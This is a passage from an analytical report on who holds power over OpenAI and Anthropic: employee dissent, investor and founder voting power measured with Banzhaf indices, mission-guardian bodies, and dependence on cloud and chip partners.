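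In Hirschman's terms, Coxon chose exit and Hubinger chose voice, though leaving also gave Coxon's voice a much larger audience. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Hubinger can still influence Anthropic's safety research, but he is also helping a company that, by his own account, isn't clearly on track to solve the problem.

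*I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) recounts that Amodei responded to Coxon by saying "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". Amodei then published a plan to keep building. If a chief executive already agrees with most of a critic's case, better arguments about the danger are unlikely to change what the company does. Amodei and Coxon seem to have disagreed mainly about whether a company that fears its competitors should continue anyway. Coxon's departure does little to settle that disagreement because Anthropic can replace one pretraining researcher, but the company would have had a harder choice if fifty had left with him.

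The resignation may have had more effect outside the company. Senator Bernie Sanders said he agreed with Coxon's concerns and would soon introduce legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Sanders had already called for AI safeguards, so Coxon probably did more to give him a good occasion for the bill than to change his views.

### Military contracts

Employees have also objected to what governments might do with their work. Curi reports that staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed prominent letters at crucial moments in their companies' dealings with the government. Anthropic researchers complicated the company's attempt to reach a deal with the Pentagon after a clash with senior officials earlier in 2026. "Complicated" could mean that they delayed a deal, changed its terms or only made the negotiators nervous, so it is unclear whether they changed any decision.

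Employee dissent had a clearer result at Google in 2018, when thousands of employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and several resigned over it. Google announced that it would not renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons. The staff almost certainly caused this, because Google had defended the work until they objected. But the contract brought in very little by Google's standards, and in February 2025 the company dropped its promise about weapons. Employees who win a concession like this may have to defend it for years, even as many of the original signatories leave.

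Signing a letter about military use usually takes a greater sacrifice than signing *Pacing the Frontier* did, because the letter opposes something the signers' employer wants to sell. Even so, resigning would be a much greater sacrifice. If the company goes ahead and nobody resigns, its leaders learn that they can ignore the next letter.

### What is left of the superstakeholder argument

Events in 2026 suggest that employees with valuable shares don't simply push their company toward profit. At OpenAI, staff argued for regulation that could raise the company's costs, and some spent their own money supporting it. At Anthropic, a researcher gave up options two months from vesting, and colleagues who stayed publicly agreed with him.

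None of this did the companies much harm, though. Employees may have stopped a private donation and hastened support for two state bills, but they didn't stop or delay a profitable model. In November 2023, when OpenAI's staff stood to lose a large share sale due within weeks, they sided against the board that had acted in the name of the charity's mission. Their motives were mixed, but the outcome is what one would expect from the Harvard chapter.

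A weaker version of the argument therefore looks about right: employees will often support safety measures that bind every developer or do their own company little harm, but they are much less likely to support one that puts their company behind its rivals. A test would be how they respond to a proposed delay to a profitable model, shortly before a share sale, while competitors carry on. If most of the senior researchers demanded the delay, that would be evidence against even the weaker version.

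If shares do distort employees' judgment, a company could change how it pays them. The Harvard chapter suggests performance share units, which grant a number of shares that depends on performance over about three years. A researcher might receive 1,200 shares if the company met its safety goals and 600 if it had a serious accident. But a board that was itself starting to favor profit could set easy targets, so the chapter suggests that an outside body such as Anthropic's trust judge whether the company met them. It cites Adam Badawi and Robert Bartlett, who found that executives nearly always meet the environmental and social goals in their pay plans.

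Three years is also too short for some of the risks. A researcher whose work contributes to a disaster in 2035 would have received all the shares long before. A longer wait would fix this, but the people a developer most wants to hire could get paid sooner elsewhere. Halving everyone's shares after an accident also gives everyone a reason to keep quiet about small accidents, which are often the best warning of large ones. The chapter doesn't discuss this problem.

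Paying employees in cash would avoid creating superstakeholders. The chapter suggests raising that cash through special bonds that reward a company for keeping to its mission, but says they would probably not attract enough investors. Its claim that start-ups have little to offer except shares is no longer true of Anthropic, which takes in billions of dollars a month. The company could shift some pay from shares to cash, but it has also promised enormous sums to its computing suppliers, and researchers who expect the shares to keep rising might refuse.

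### Who can afford to object

In May 2024, Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team responsible for controlling future superhuman systems, resigned and said that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", as Fortune (2024) reported. He now works at Anthropic, a competitor. Many others who left OpenAI said very little in public, possibly because of their exit agreements. The journalist Kelsey Piper soon reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that its documents allowed it to take back vested shares from those who refused.

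Staff who resign normally lose only their unvested shares, but these terms also put years of past pay at risk. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024, refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. Leaving usually makes it easier to speak out, but it became harder for anyone who signed, because the promise had no end date.

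Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Piper then published company documents with Altman's signature that gave OpenAI the power to do so. This makes it harder to believe that he didn't know, though chief executives sign many things they haven't read closely. Within days of the first report, OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promises. It gave way faster than in most of the disputes of 2026, probably because nobody wanted to defend the terms in public and the company lost almost nothing by dropping them.

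Employees are still bound by confidentiality rules, and whistleblower laws protect only some disclosures. On October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, which may make others more careful, whether or not the dismissals were justified. Employees whose visas depend on their jobs also take a greater risk by resigning than citizens do.

Senior researchers have much less to fear from these risks. Someone who has already sold several million dollars in shares can afford to leave, and a company that has spent months recruiting them will put up with some embarrassing posts. An office manager at the same company may have the same worries about AI but much less money and no rival company trying to hire them. Nearly everyone at OpenAI signed the letter of November 2023, and the office managers' signatures mattered because the researchers had signed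 too.

Public dissent is a poor guide to what the whole staff thinks. Sales staff who want a model released on time have no reason to write an open letter, since that is already the company's plan.

Contractors have the least power. People who label training data through an outsourcing firm hold no shares and usually aren't on the developer's Slack, and the firm can replace them within days. The Harvard chapter argues that workers who receive only a salary want a stable employer, because they share in the losses from a risky strategy but not in the profits. By that reasoning, contractors should prefer caution more than employees do. The argument may not fully apply to them, since a developer that trains more models also orders more labelling. But if it is even roughly right, developers can most easily ignore the workers who have the strongest financial reason to want them to be careful.

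The researchers' own leverage may not last either, because it depends on their skills being scarce. *Pacing the Frontier* warned that companies might soon automate AI research. A developer whose models could do most of its senior researchers' work would lose much less if they walked out. Employees who want a lasting say in how their companies use AI would be wise to get it in writing while the companies still need them.

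## Investors and the bodies meant to protect a company's mission

Employees who dislike a decision can stop working, but investors have already handed over their money, so their options are to vote, sell their shares or refuse to invest more. How much power this gives them depends on which shares they hold, and at OpenAI and Anthropic no investor can buy control of the board. Most of that control belongs to a mission guardian, which is a trust or foundation with power over a company to protect its stated purpose. Anthropic's guardian is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, and OpenAI's is the OpenAI Foundation.

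### What investors can vote on, sell or withhold

A venture fund invests early, expects many of its companies to fail, and needs a few to repay it many times over. It usually buys preferred shares, which come with negotiated rights. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that before the company's stock market listing, holders of voting preferred shares elected one of its seven directors, Yasmin Razavi of the venture firm Spark Capital. Certain new issues of stock, such as a new share plan for employees, triggered terms protecting existing investors from dilution unless Razavi approved them.

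A strategic partner invests partly to win the company's business. Amazon and Google hold Anthropic shares without general votes, so their leverage as investors comes from money they haven't paid yet. In April 2026, Google committed up to $40 billion, but $30 billion depended on milestones (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that $20 billion was still outstanding just before the listing. Google then bought $10 billion of shares in a private sale alongside the listing. That purchase counted toward the commitment, leaving Google only $10 billion to withhold. The chip designer AMD likewise paid half of a $5 billion commitment early.

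Public shareholders can vote their shares and sell them on any trading day. A single small sale has no real effect, but heavy selling lowers the share price, which reduces the value of employees' shares and makes raising capital more expensive. According to Anthropic (2026), its public offering was 1.127 billion shares, or about 6% of the company. Existing shareholders sold about 24 million of those shares, and Anthropic sold the rest.

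Anthropic's seven co-founders are also investors, but their ordinary shares amount to about 9% of the company, which would give them limited voting power if each share had one vote. To increase that power, the company asked its existing shareholders to approve a special founder share, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The venture funds and other early backers could have resisted at that point, but they had much less bargaining power afterwards.

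| Investor in Anthropic | Can vote on | Can sell | Can refuse to fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venture fund | One board seat before the listing, then only an ordinary shareholder's vote | Yes, after any waiting period | Later share sales |
| Strategic partner | Almost nothing | Yes, and the shares gain votes if the buyer is unaffiliated | Money tied to unmet milestones |
| Public shareholder | General matters, with 49.9% of the votes shared among all ordinary shares | Yes, on any trading day | Later share sales |
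| Founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes as a group | Yes, while keeping the special vote | Very little |

Investors have little leverage over Anthropic for now if they threaten to withhold funding. Zinner reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from the public offering and the private sale, and that about $70.7 billion of its commitments fell due in the year after September 30. The new money alone would cover more than a year and a half of commitments at that rate. But the company's commitments total roughly $900 billion, so investors may well regain this leverage before the end of the decade.

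### Why a share of votes is not a share of power

Suppose three shareholders have 40%, 35% and 25% of the votes, and a motion needs more than half. They have equal voting power despite their different shares, because none of them can pass a motion alone and any two can pass one together.

In 1965, the American lawyer John Banzhaf proposed a way to measure voting power. In every coalition with enough votes to win, each member whose departure would make the coalition lose gets one "swing." A voter's Banzhaf index is that voter's share of all swings.

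| Winning coalition | Votes | Members with a swing |
|---|---|---|
| 40 and 35 | 75% | Both |
| 40 and 25 | 65% | Both |
| 35 and 25 | 60% | Both |
| All three | 100% | None, since any two can win without the third |

There are six swings and each shareholder has two, so each has an index of one third.

If one bloc has 50.1% of the votes, a coalition wins if and only if it includes that bloc. The bloc therefore has all the swings and an index of 1. The other shareholders each have an index of 0, however many there are.

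Banzhaf's best-known example was the county board of Nassau County, New York, whose six members had 9, 9, 7, 3, 1 and 1 votes. A motion needed 16 votes to pass. Any two of the three members with the most votes could pass it, and the other three could never change a result, although they had five votes between them.

The index measures formal authority in a particular vote. It treats every coalition as equally likely and leaves out threats to resign or withhold money, so it would not have helped predict what happened at OpenAI in November 2023.

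### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Applying the index to Anthropic requires knowing what each class of share can vote on. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, describes five classes.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other ordinary shareholders, including the founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
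| N | Mainly strategic partners | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The general vote decides most shareholder matters and elects three of the seven directors. The 50.1% example applies almost exactly to this vote. As Lichtenberg notes, Anthropic warned buyers of Class A shares that they generally wouldn't affect the outcome "regardless of how they vote", which amounts to an index of 0. Neither issuing more Class A shares nor selling Amazon's stake to a buyer who could vote it would dilute the founders' 50.1%.

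If most of the founders can't agree on how to use the Class F share, its votes follow the split among Class A votes, so the ordinary shareholders decide instead. If each founder has one vote, this can't happen when all seven vote on a yes-or-no question, because at least four must be on the same side. Those four could settle the matter with about 5% of the company between them. A deadlock could happen if someone abstained, or if a founder left and the remaining six split evenly.

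The Class F share disappears once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. After that, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article on the filing, directors will serve three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election at a time. Staggered terms are an old defence against hostile takeovers because a new owner can't replace the whole board at once.

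But none of this applies to the other four board seats, which the trust fills through its own share. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, rightly warns against adding the founders' power to the trust's as if both were percentages of one vote, because each controls a different election.

### What the trust can do

The trust has five seats, one of which was vacant at the time of the offering. Its members were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. They serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and choose new trustees by majority vote. Three trustees could therefore pick most of Anthropic's board. The founders helped select the first trustees, but neither they nor the shareholders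 choose new ones.

Trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management, so they can't forbid the release of a model that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wants to launch. To stop it, they would have to persuade a majority of the directors to step in, or replace some of the directors they elect until a majority agreed. That majority could overrule Amodei or dismiss him as chief executive, though he would presumably remain a director because the founders' vote fills his seat. The process could easily take longer than a product launch.

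Even the board's part in such a decision is unclear. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker for *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026) that he hadn't seen any explicit requirement for management to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. The trust may at least get advance warning, since the charter in force shortly before the offering required Anthropic to notify the trust before certain actions, including transferring a sufficiently capable model.

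### How founders and employees can check the trust

The trust has less control over one of its four board seats than over the others. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese article based on TechCrunch's reporting, says the trust needs the approval of the board's nominating committee to appoint this "designated" director, or to remove them without alleging misconduct. If the committee refuses, Anthropic's employees vote on the decision. Daniela Amodei, the company's president and Dario's sister, sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally requires such committees to be independent of management, but it exempts companies that a single holder controls, and Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board.

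Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. That looks right for a dispute over the designated seat, but being able to reject a nominee doesn't necessarily mean they can fill the seat with their own candidate.

On a board of seven, a motion needs four votes. If the founders' three directors vote together, the trust's three secure directors vote together, and the designated director is independent of both, then any two of these parties can pass a motion and none can pass it alone, as with the holders of 40%, 35% and 25%. The designated director therefore has a third of the voting power, the same as each group of three.

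If the trust ever wanted to dismiss Amodei against the founders' wishes, the result could depend on whom the staff had accepted in that seat. At OpenAI in 2023, employees had no formal authority over the chief executive's job and got their way by threatening to leave. Anthropic has given its employees a small amount of formal authority that could affect who holds that job.

The directors elected by the trust have also not always held a majority of the board. One of them, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026, and the board still had an empty seat in late October. That left three trust-elected directors and three others, the two Amodeis and Razavi. Under the charter at the time, the chief executive broke ties, so those three could have won any vote that split the board this way.

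The index measures how much power the tie-break gave the chief executive. With six directors voting independently, the chief executive has 20 of the 60 swings and each of the other five has 8, or a third of the voting power against 13% each. The trust could have removed this advantage by filling the seat. It may have had trouble finding someone suitable, but five months is a long time to give up a majority meant to protect the company's mission.

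### What changed after 2023

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, the trust was to elect one of five directors at first and a majority within four years, depending on time and on how much money the company raised. The trust has had the right to elect four of seven since February 2026, which is within that schedule. It filled the fourth seat in April and lost Kreps in May, so directors it had elected seem to have held a majority for only about a month before the offering.

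The larger change is in who can overrule the trust. The 2023 design had a "failsafe" that let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic defended this as a precaution in case the experiment went wrong. Critics worried that outside investors could use the failsafe to remove an obstacle to profit. Nobody outside the company could judge that risk, because Anthropic didn't publish the trust agreement.

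Loops found no such override in the charter that applied in early October 2026. Converting the trust's share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent, so any power to dissolve the trust had to be in the trust's own agreement, which was still unpublished. Investors should be less of a threat to the trust after the listing, since the largest of them can't vote and the rest can't outvote the founders. The founders and, on one seat, the employees are now best placed to resist the trust.

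Whether founder control protects a company's mission depends on how the founders use it. Founders who can ignore shareholders demanding an early release can also resist a trust that wants a later one.

### OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025

The OpenAI Foundation, which is meant to protect OpenAI's mission, has more formal power than its counterpart at Anthropic. Under the October 2025 restructuring, it can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. At the time, the foundation held 26% of the shares, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. If shares had carried equal votes and the employees and other investors had voted as a bloc, the foundation, Microsoft and that bloc would each have had a Banzhaf index (a measure of voting power) of one third. Because the foundation can appoint and remove every director, its index in board elections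 is 1.

The foundation owes this partly to the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. Both oversee charities, and either could have gone to court to stop one from giving up its assets for too little. Under an earlier version of the plan, the nonprofit would mainly have handed out grants. After months of negotiation, both attorneys general declined to object to a revised version, subject to conditions.

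Most of the conditions concern safety. On safety and security issues, the commercial company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This is much stricter than the duty of directors at an ordinary public benefit corporation, who must balance the two. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes or halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The committee's chair can't be a director of the commercial company but may attend its board meetings. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general of significant changes to its governance.

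The mission-only rule has a gap because it applies only after someone decides that a question is about safety. A plan to cut testing from six weeks to three is clearly about safety, but the company might present it to the board as a change to the launch date.

The committee can stop a release, but it doesn't make the initial decision. Stokel-Walker explains that an internal group assesses a model's risks, and Altman or someone designated in his place then decides whether it is safe enough to release. The committee has to notice a problem and step in, so it depends on what the company tells it.

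| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Guardian | Long-Term Benefit Trust | OpenAI Foundation |
| Directors it elects | Four of seven, one subject to a check | All |
| Financial interest in the company | None intended | A stake worth well over $100 billion |
| Power to stop a release | Only through the directors | Directly, through its safety committee |
| Who can hold it in check | Founders, and employees on one seat | The attorneys general |

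Many of the foundation's directors are also on the commercial company's board, so in practice they oversee themselves. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit tax law, thinks the final settlement is stronger than the earlier proposals, but told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The foundation also received the right to more shares if the company's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. This may make it harder for the foundation to order a costly delay.

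Part of OpenAI's answer is that some directors sit on only one of the two boards. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and one of the first members of Anthropic's trust, joined that board in September 2026 and observes the commercial board without a vote. But they are two among many and can't appoint or remove directors by themselves.

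### Guardians that do harm

The legal scholars Fried and Reiter argue that mission guardians can harm both a company's investors and its mission. They point to Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker Unilever bought in 2000. The sale agreement created an independent board to protect the brand's social mission and gave Unilever the final say on finances and operations.

In 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied Palestinian territories. Several American states responded by selling their holdings in its parent company, Unilever. In 2022, Unilever sold the brand's Israeli business to its local licensee, who went on selling there. Ben & Jerry's independent board sued Unilever and failed to win an injunction. The two sides settled but returned to court in 2024. Co-founder Jerry Greenfield resigned in 2025, saying that the company had lost its independence.

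Unilever's investors therefore got lawsuits and political trouble. The independent board didn't get what it wanted either, and ended up with less influence over the brand in Israel than it had before it acted.

The comparison is useful, but it supports a warning against weak guardians at least as well as a warning against having guardians at all. The board failed because Unilever could sell the business without its consent. If Unilever had needed that consent, investors might have lost more, but the ice cream sales would have stopped.

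OpenAI in November 2023 is a better example for Fried and Reiter, because its board had full authority over the chief executive's job. When the directors fired him, they endangered both the employees' share sale and the charity's control over OpenAI's work. If a board can dismiss people but can't replace them, dismissing them may destroy the mission the board is meant to protect.

Anthropic's trust has features that could make such mistakes more likely. Its members are meant to have no financial interest in the company, so they would lose no money if they were wrong about a delay that cost shareholders $100 billion. They choose their own successors. Their goal, the long-term benefit of humanity, is so broad that almost any decision could be defended as serving it. Frazier called relying on a few such people "a gamble of sorts".

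Judging by the filing, Anthropic's reply seems to be that nobody has to rely on the trustees alone. The founders, whom the company considers "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", fill three seats, and employees can back them on a fourth. OpenAI's reply is that its foundation gets richer as the company does and can spend the money on its charitable work, so it has a reason not to damage the business carelessly. But giving founders a check on the trust, or a foundation a fortune in shares, makes justified interventions less likely as well as reckless ones.

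Fried and Reiter's case would be stronger if a guardian blocked a release for safety reasons, the company lost customers and key researchers, and a competitor released something just as dangerous a month later, leaving both investors and the mission worse off. Their case would be weaker if a guardian imposed a delay, testers used the time to find and fix a serious flaw, and most of the staff and customers stayed. A fall in the share price on the day the company announced the guardian's decision wouldn't show much either way, since safety measures usually cost money.

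### Guardians too weak to matter

Other critics worry instead that Anthropic's trust has too little power. In 2024, the AI safety writer Zach Stein-Perlman suggested that it might be powerless, since shareholders could overrule it on terms the company wouldn't disclose. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run the company for as long as enough of them stay, and sees the trust as a body for good governance, not AI safety. Its membership fits that description, since none of the four trustees is known mainly for work on the risks of AI.

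The terms in Anthropic's filing partly address these criticisms. The trust has a firm right to elect three directors, and the founders can't reject its choice of a fourth without the employees' help. As the founders leave, the trust's relative power will grow. Once the Class F share is gone, ordinary shareholders will decide the remaining seats, and they will find it harder to act together than the seven founders do. The filing also covers what happens if someone outside the trust acquires its share. Directors would still have to follow the rules on the company's public benefit purpose, but the new controller could choose directors who interpreted those rules very loosely.

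A right to elect directors is useful only if the directors are willing to oppose management. Directors work with executives for years, depend on them for information, and know that dismissing a popular chief executive could cause many employees to quit. OpenAI's board had more formal authority in 2023 than Anthropic's trust has now, but under pressure from employees and investors it reinstated Sam Altman as chief executive days after firing him.

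For now, the critics who call these guardians weak have the better evidence. Anthropic's trust left one of its board seats empty for months, the trust agreement was still unpublished weeks before the offering, and the founders have ways to resist the trust. OpenAI's foundation has stronger powers but shares most of its directors with the company it oversees. Fried and Reiter's worry becomes more serious once Anthropic's founders have gone, because the few trustees, who choose one another, will then face far fewer checks.

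A public disagreement between management and one of these bodies would be a clear test of the body's power. If OpenAI released a model after its safety committee had asked for a halt, and every director kept their seat, that would show the committee has very little power. The equivalent at Anthropic would be a release that most of the trust-elected directors opposed, after which the trustees did nothing. If one of these bodies instead imposed a halt that management opposed, and it lasted for months while competitors went ahead, that would be strong evidence that the body matters. The evidence would be even stronger if the halt came shortly before a large share sale.

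A protective body that never visibly acts is harder to interpret. It might be powerless, or managers might drop risky plans because they expect it to object. Internal records could show which is true, for example by documenting that executives postponed a launch after a director raised concerns, but such records usually become public only through lawsuits. Anthropic could make this easier to judge by publishing the full trust agreement and reporting whenever the nominating committee refuses one of the trust's choices. OpenAI could report each time its safety committee requires a change, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

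## Partner platforms: supplier, investor, customer and rival at once

Partner platforms supply a developer's computing power or distribute its models. They exert influence mostly through contracts, whereas shareholders and mission guardians act mostly through votes. Partner platforms are hard to map because one company can have several interests in the same decision. If Anthropic asked Google for 100,000 more chips, Google's cloud salespeople would want to agree, while the researchers training Google's own Gemini models would want to keep the chips. Google's interest as an Anthropic shareholder might also favor agreeing. A map can list each role separately, but Google will give a single answer, and outsiders may never learn which role decided it.

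### Who does what for whom

All five companies in the table also develop AI models, so each is a rival to some degree.

| Partner | Developer | Share of the developer | Computing the developer has agreed to buy | Distribution of its models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | OpenAI | About 23–24% (estimate) | $250 billion, agreed in October 2025 | Sells them on Azure, its cloud, where new products normally appear first |
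| Microsoft | Anthropic | Undisclosed, after a pledge of up to $5 billion | At least $44.9 billion through May 2033 | Sells Claude through its cloud |
| Amazon | OpenAI | About 5% | About $138 billion (estimate) | Free to sell all OpenAI products since April 2026 |
| Amazon | Anthropic | 14.6%, non-voting | At least $110.0 billion through April 2036 | Sells Claude through its Bedrock service |
| Google | OpenAI | None known | Undisclosed | Free to sell all OpenAI products since April 2026 |
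| Google | Anthropic | 13.4%, non-voting | At least $121.3 billion through July 2033 | Sells Claude through its cloud |
| Nvidia | OpenAI | About 3.6% (estimate) | No clear total, since cloud companies buy many of the chips | None |
| Nvidia | Anthropic | Undisclosed, after a pledge of up to $10 billion | No clear total, for the same reason | None |
| Apple | OpenAI | None known | None known | Added ChatGPT to Siri in 2024 |
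| Apple | Anthropic | None known | None known | Offers Claude in Xcode, its programming tool |

The minimums for Anthropic come from its amended filing, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). The Microsoft and Nvidia pledges come from AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $248 billion of contracts between Amazon and the two developers, and Amazon's figure for OpenAI is that total minus Anthropic's $110 billion minimum. Nvidia's share of OpenAI assumes that its whole $30 billion bought new shares at February's valuation.

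The amounts aren't strictly comparable. Anthropic's are minimums, but OpenAI publishes no such filing, and most of its contracts have no disclosed cancellation terms.

### Power as the other side's dependence

In *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), the sociologist Richard Emerson argued that one party's power over another equals the other's dependence on it. Dependence rises with how much a party wants what the other controls, and falls as the party finds other ways to get it. Power can therefore shift because of events outside the relationship.

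A rough measure of a party's dependence is how much it would lose by switching to its best alternative. Suppose a developer earns $10 billion a year using one supplier's chips, but could find only enough replacements to earn $4 billion. It would lose $6 billion by leaving. The supplier collects $5 billion in rent and could rent the chips to someone else for $4.5 billion, so it would lose only $500 million and has far more leverage.

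If demand for chips collapsed, the developer could easily find replacements, so leaving would cost it perhaps $1 billion. The supplier could rent its chips to others for only $1 billion and would lose $4 billion. The advantage would shift from the supplier to the developer without any change to their contract.

Emerson listed four things the weaker party can do: want the resource less, find other sources, join forces with others in the same position, or give the stronger party more reason to value the relationship. OpenAI has mostly looked for other sources.

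### Microsoft and OpenAI, 2019 to 2026

In July 2019, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider (OpenAI, 2019). SiliconANGLE later dated the exclusivity to 2023, but OpenAI's announcement is better evidence. OpenAI had used Microsoft's cloud since 2016, but GeekWire noted that it had also worked with Google's, so OpenAI was giving up an alternative in return for money. Microsoft gained leverage from the deal because OpenAI did not yet sell a product that Microsoft needed.

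OpenAI kept one strong source of leverage over Microsoft. Microsoft's rights to its technology were to change once OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), and OpenAI alone could decide when that had happened. Fortune (2025) describes this as a possible way to end or alter Microsoft's rights, and reports that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration. Microsoft also could not pursue AGI without OpenAI until October 2025, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*.

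The AGI clause gave OpenAI leverage, but probably less than it appeared to. Declaring AGI would have antagonised Microsoft, which ran OpenAI's models and would almost certainly have gone to court over whether the declaration was true. The clause was more useful as a concession to offer in negotiations.

ChatGPT's success made Microsoft more dependent on OpenAI, because Microsoft had built its own AI products on OpenAI's models. In November 2023 it was willing to hire nearly all of OpenAI's staff to keep them from going to competitors. It then looked for substitutes. In March 2024 it hired Mustafa Suleyman and most of the start-up Inflection's staff to build its own models. In 2025 it added Anthropic's Claude to its Copilot assistant and agreed to invest in Anthropic.

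OpenAI was also looking for other suppliers. In January 2025 Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing and kept only a right of first refusal, the chance to take each new order before anyone else. This change gave OpenAI leverage. OpenAI has since signed a contract with Oracle worth about $300 billion, according to AIStockWire.

The October 2025 agreement is harder to score. OpenAI wanted to restructure, and Microsoft could block that. In return for its support, OpenAI (2025) reported, Microsoft got:

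- rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including any built after AGI
- an independent panel to check any declaration that OpenAI had reached AGI
- freedom to pursue AGI alone or with others
- a further $250 billion of orders for its cloud.

OpenAI got its restructuring and an end to the right of first refusal. It could also release some open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) and sell to American national security agencies through any cloud. But products offered through its API, the interface that lets other companies build on its models, had to stay on Azure.

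Microsoft came out slightly ahead in this round because OpenAI lost its only way to threaten Microsoft's rights unilaterally. The effect of the $250 billion order is less clear, since it ties OpenAI to Azure but also gives Microsoft a stake in OpenAI's ability to pay.

Amazon's $50 billion investment in OpenAI in February 2026 changed the balance of power between OpenAI and Microsoft. As part of the deal, OpenAI planned to use 2 gigawatts of capacity on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip. Directions on Microsoft (2026) reports that Microsoft "made some noises" about disputing the deal but didn't take legal action. In April, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, complained in a memo quoted by Index.vn that the Microsoft partnership was limiting OpenAI's reach among business customers.

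Later that month the two companies revised the contract again, at least the third revision since the start of 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026). OpenAI can now sell all its products through any cloud, and Microsoft keeps only a non-exclusive licence through 2032. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) explains that, in exchange, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of revenue from the OpenAI products it resells.

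OpenAI must still pay Microsoft 20% of its revenue through 2030, up to an undisclosed cap. The payments continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The programmer Willison (2026) is surely right that this means the AGI clause no longer applies, though the companies had said in February that it was unchanged. Microsoft got more predictable payments from this revision, and OpenAI gained leverage because it had already found another large investor, supplier and sales channel.

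Microsoft and OpenAI still depend heavily on each other. Prior (2026), in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*, reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $24.1 billion in the year to June 2026 and still owed it $6.0 billion at the end, about three months' worth at the year's average rate. An estimate in Corden (2026), *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, attributes most of Microsoft's AI revenue to OpenAI. OpenAI in turn spent about 81% of its cost of revenue, roughly what it spends delivering its products, with Microsoft, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* in the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors.

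OpenAI accounts for only about 11% of Microsoft's total revenue, so it would suffer more than Microsoft from a sudden break between them. That should change as Oracle and Amazon deliver the capacity OpenAI has ordered.

### Anthropic's many suppliers

Anthropic never relied on a single cloud as heavily as OpenAI did. Forkast lists chips from Amazon (Trainium), Google (TPUs) and AMD among Anthropic's sources of computing power, along with Microsoft's cloud and a SpaceXAI data centre in Memphis. Making models run well on several kinds of chip takes a lot of engineering, but by Emerson's rule it could be worth the effort, because Anthropic can send new work to another supplier if one asks for too much.

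Anthropic's contracts limit how far it can bargain by moving work between suppliers. According to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), it can end its agreements with Google, Amazon or Microsoft only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach, though it can also cancel Microsoft capacity that never arrives. If it moved work from Amazon to Google and fell below Amazon's minimum, it would generally have to pay the difference. A second supplier is good protection against a breakdown, but it gives Anthropic much less bargaining power if Anthropic has to pay the first one anyway.

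EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that Anthropic expects about half of its purchase and lease obligations, $451.6 billion, to come due before the end of 2030. AIStockWire counts only $671.5 billion of computing contracts and lists about two thirds of that amount as non-cancelable.

The agreements with SpaceXAI are in some ways riskier. Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion over terms running into 2029, at about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity arrives. But after initial periods ending in January and March 2027, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. SpaceXAI trains competing models, and Elon Musk could decide next spring to train them on the chips Anthropic is using.

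It would be an expensive decision. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, compared the yearly value of Anthropic's contracts with each supplier's total revenue:

| Supplier | Anthropic's yearly commitment as a share of the supplier's revenue |
|---|---|
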